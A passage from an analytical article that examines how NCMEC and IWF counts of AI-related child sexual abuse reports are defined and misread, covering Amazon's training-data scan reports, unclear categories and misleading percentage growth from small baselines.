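Ranking OpenAI first instead would repeat the original mistake, because its 75,000 reports aren't a count of AI-generated images either. OpenAI has said that it reports uploads and requests as well as other abuse material, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Its reports also made up 71% of the total without Amazon's. When one company supplies most of a total, a change in its scanning policy can look like a change in the amount of misuse. An analyst can check for this by recalculating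 the total without each large contributor. Here it falls from 485,000 to 105,000 without Amazon, and to 30,000 without either company.

### From 1.5 million reports to 7,000

On 31 March 2026, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) broke down the total for the whole of 2025, which had reached 1.5 million:

| Type of report | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI division | 1.1 million |
| Users applying AI tools to an abuse file, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
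| Some link to generative AI, but too little detail to tell what | over 133,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate abuse material | over 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | about 3,000 |

The rows add up to about 1.43 million, so roughly 70,000 reports are missing. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) reports that NCMEC could not determine AI's role in more than 200,000 reports. If the missing reports belong with the 133,000 unclear ones, the total is about 203,000, which matches that figure.

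The number of AI abuse reports in 2025 therefore depends on the definition. Counting every report with a link to generative AI gives 1.5 million, and leaving out Amazon gives about 400,000. In its annual report, NCMEC counts 182,000 reports in which offenders possessed, generated or tried to generate AI abuse material. That figure matches the sum of three rows in the table, including the 145,000 reports without text prompts. Dropping those 145,000 leaves 37,000, and dropping attempts as well leaves 7,000.

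A Poisson interval around 7,000 would be about 2% either way, so sampling error matters little compared with the unclear reports and the attempts, which could include many more cases of finished material. If all of them did, the number would be about 385,000, or 55 times as high.

The choice of total also determines the apparent growth from 2024. Compared with the 67,000 reports that year, 1.5 million is a 22-fold increase and 400,000 is a sixfold one. The 7,000 figure can't be validly compared with the 2024 total, which includes every kind of report, so the 90% difference between them doesn't show a fall. The sixfold increase is not quite a fair comparison either, because it excludes Amazon from only one of the two years. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of them had the box ticked, the other companies filed about 36,000 that year, and their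 total grew elevenfold.

### Why "almost nothing" is also wrong

After Bloomberg's story, the correction went too far. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". Pfefferkorn took this to mean that there were very few reports of AI-generated abuse material and that there had never been a massive increase.

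NCMEC's breakdown two months later is hard to reconcile with that. The about 400,000 reports from other sources are few only in comparison with Amazon's 1.1 million. The 145,000 reports of people using AI tools on abuse files may include many in which the tool refused or produced nothing, but they still describe attempts to misuse AI, unlike the reports from Amazon's scans.

Companies also fail to flag AI-generated files. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while companies marked just over 11,000. Even if all the companies' labels were right, they caught only about 7% of what NCMEC's staff did. Amazon's reports probably aren't counted in the 11,000 because they didn't include the files. Subtracting Amazon therefore removes a million reports that were labelled as AI-related but contained no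 AI-generated material, but it doesn't correct for the companies' failure to label most of the files that were AI-generated.

The 158,000 isn't a count of reports, offenders or children, since one report can contain many files and one offender can generate thousands. NCMEC also counts more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse material whom investigators identified in 2024 and 2025. That number is far smaller than the 1.5 million, but it is the only one of these figures that measures how many children were harmed, and it leaves out those nobody has identified.

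### Who could have prevented the misreading

Pfefferkorn blames both organisations. Amazon could have explained at the outset that its reports came from automated scans of training data, which used a loose threshold and probably produced many false positives. NCMEC had known for at least a year that companies used the checkbox in different ways, and it controls the form. Pfefferkorn argues that the confusion misled Congress about NCMEC's needs and was unfair to Amazon, which had been trying to keep abuse images out of its models.

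NCMEC replied on 30 January that it was in the early stages of a multi-year project to allow "more granular and clearer reporting". It said that even a good form depends on what companies enter, and that Amazon had supplied neither the files nor their hashes. It also said it had learned of the false positives only the week before. NCMEC later told the Senate that none of the 1.1 million reports was actionable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*.

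In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon defends itself by saying it warned NCMEC in 2024 that reports from this channel would lack the information needed to act on them. It kept the channel separate so that these reports wouldn't dilute its others. That was a reasonable precaution, and it lets analysts subtract Amazon's reports easily. But the company's claim that it lacked the necessary data has looked weaker since April, when it gave NCMEC the available web addresses for confirmed material.

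A checkbox for "found in training data" would have prevented the July headlines with almost no extra work for Amazon. Human review would still have been needed to find that 99.6% of the reports were false alarms.

Most of the known changes since then have been to company practices. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* summarises an August 2026 update from NCMEC. By then, Amazon had people check matches from the public web before reporting them, and its reports included the matches' source addresses. The update lists no change to the form. A May 2026 copy of ROOST's *NCMEC Reporting*, the documentation for an open-source reporting tool, still had a single AI label, for a file "believed to be generated by AI". In June, US senator Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC to define a "generative AI nexus" and give separate counts for chatbot conversations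 and AI-generated images. According to EconoTimes, the child-safety institute Childlight wants separate categories for wholly synthetic images, altered pictures of real children and mixtures of the two.

### Percentage growth from a small base

Even with consistent definitions, percentages can mislead when the starting figure is small. NCMEC's AI-related reports rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, an increase of 62,300, or 1,325%. Without Amazon's reports, the total rose to 400,000 in 2025, an increase of about 333,000, or about 500%. The percentage increase was therefore much smaller in 2025, even though NCMEC added far more reports that year.

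With 4,700 reports, chance would move the starting figure by only about 3% either way. But it is a weak baseline, because 2023 was the first year NCMEC tracked these reports, and the form had no option for flagging AI-generated files until that October. Part of the 1,325% rise must reflect companies learning to use a new category. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by a similar 1,149% between 2023 and 2025, from 8,480 to 105,877, which NCMEC attributes to a 2024 law that made reporting compulsory.

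The most striking figure came from a much smaller base. In *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit that finds abuse material online, announced a "frightening" 26,362% rise in realistic AI videos, from the 13 its analysts found in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. The percentage is correct, but one more video in 2024 would have cut it to 24,471%, whereas one more in 2025 would have added only 8 percentage points. Even if the finds were independent, the increase could be anywhere from about 155-fold to 500-fold, because an exact Poisson interval for the 13 runs from 6.9 to 22.2.

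The half-year figures show how unstable such percentages are. The IWF found two videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025, a rise of 64,200%. The full-year percentage rise was less than half as large, although analysts found more videos in the second half of 2025 than in the first.

The increase from 13 videos found to 3,440 is too large to be due to chance, but it is less certain how much of it reflects an increase in videos made. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says that the count depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and suggests that better open-source video models may have led offenders to switch from still images to video. The combined total supports the idea of a switch. AI images and videos together rose by only 14% in 2025, to 8,029, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record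 high*. Since 3,443 of those were videos (the IWF had revised its count slightly), still images must have fallen by about a third. AI videos made up 5.4% of the 63,682 criminal videos in IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*.

The fall in still images didn't last. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40% in the headline understates the change because it compares six months with twelve. The monthly pace was about 180% higher than in 2025, but only about 80% higher than in 2024, because 2025 was a low year for still images.
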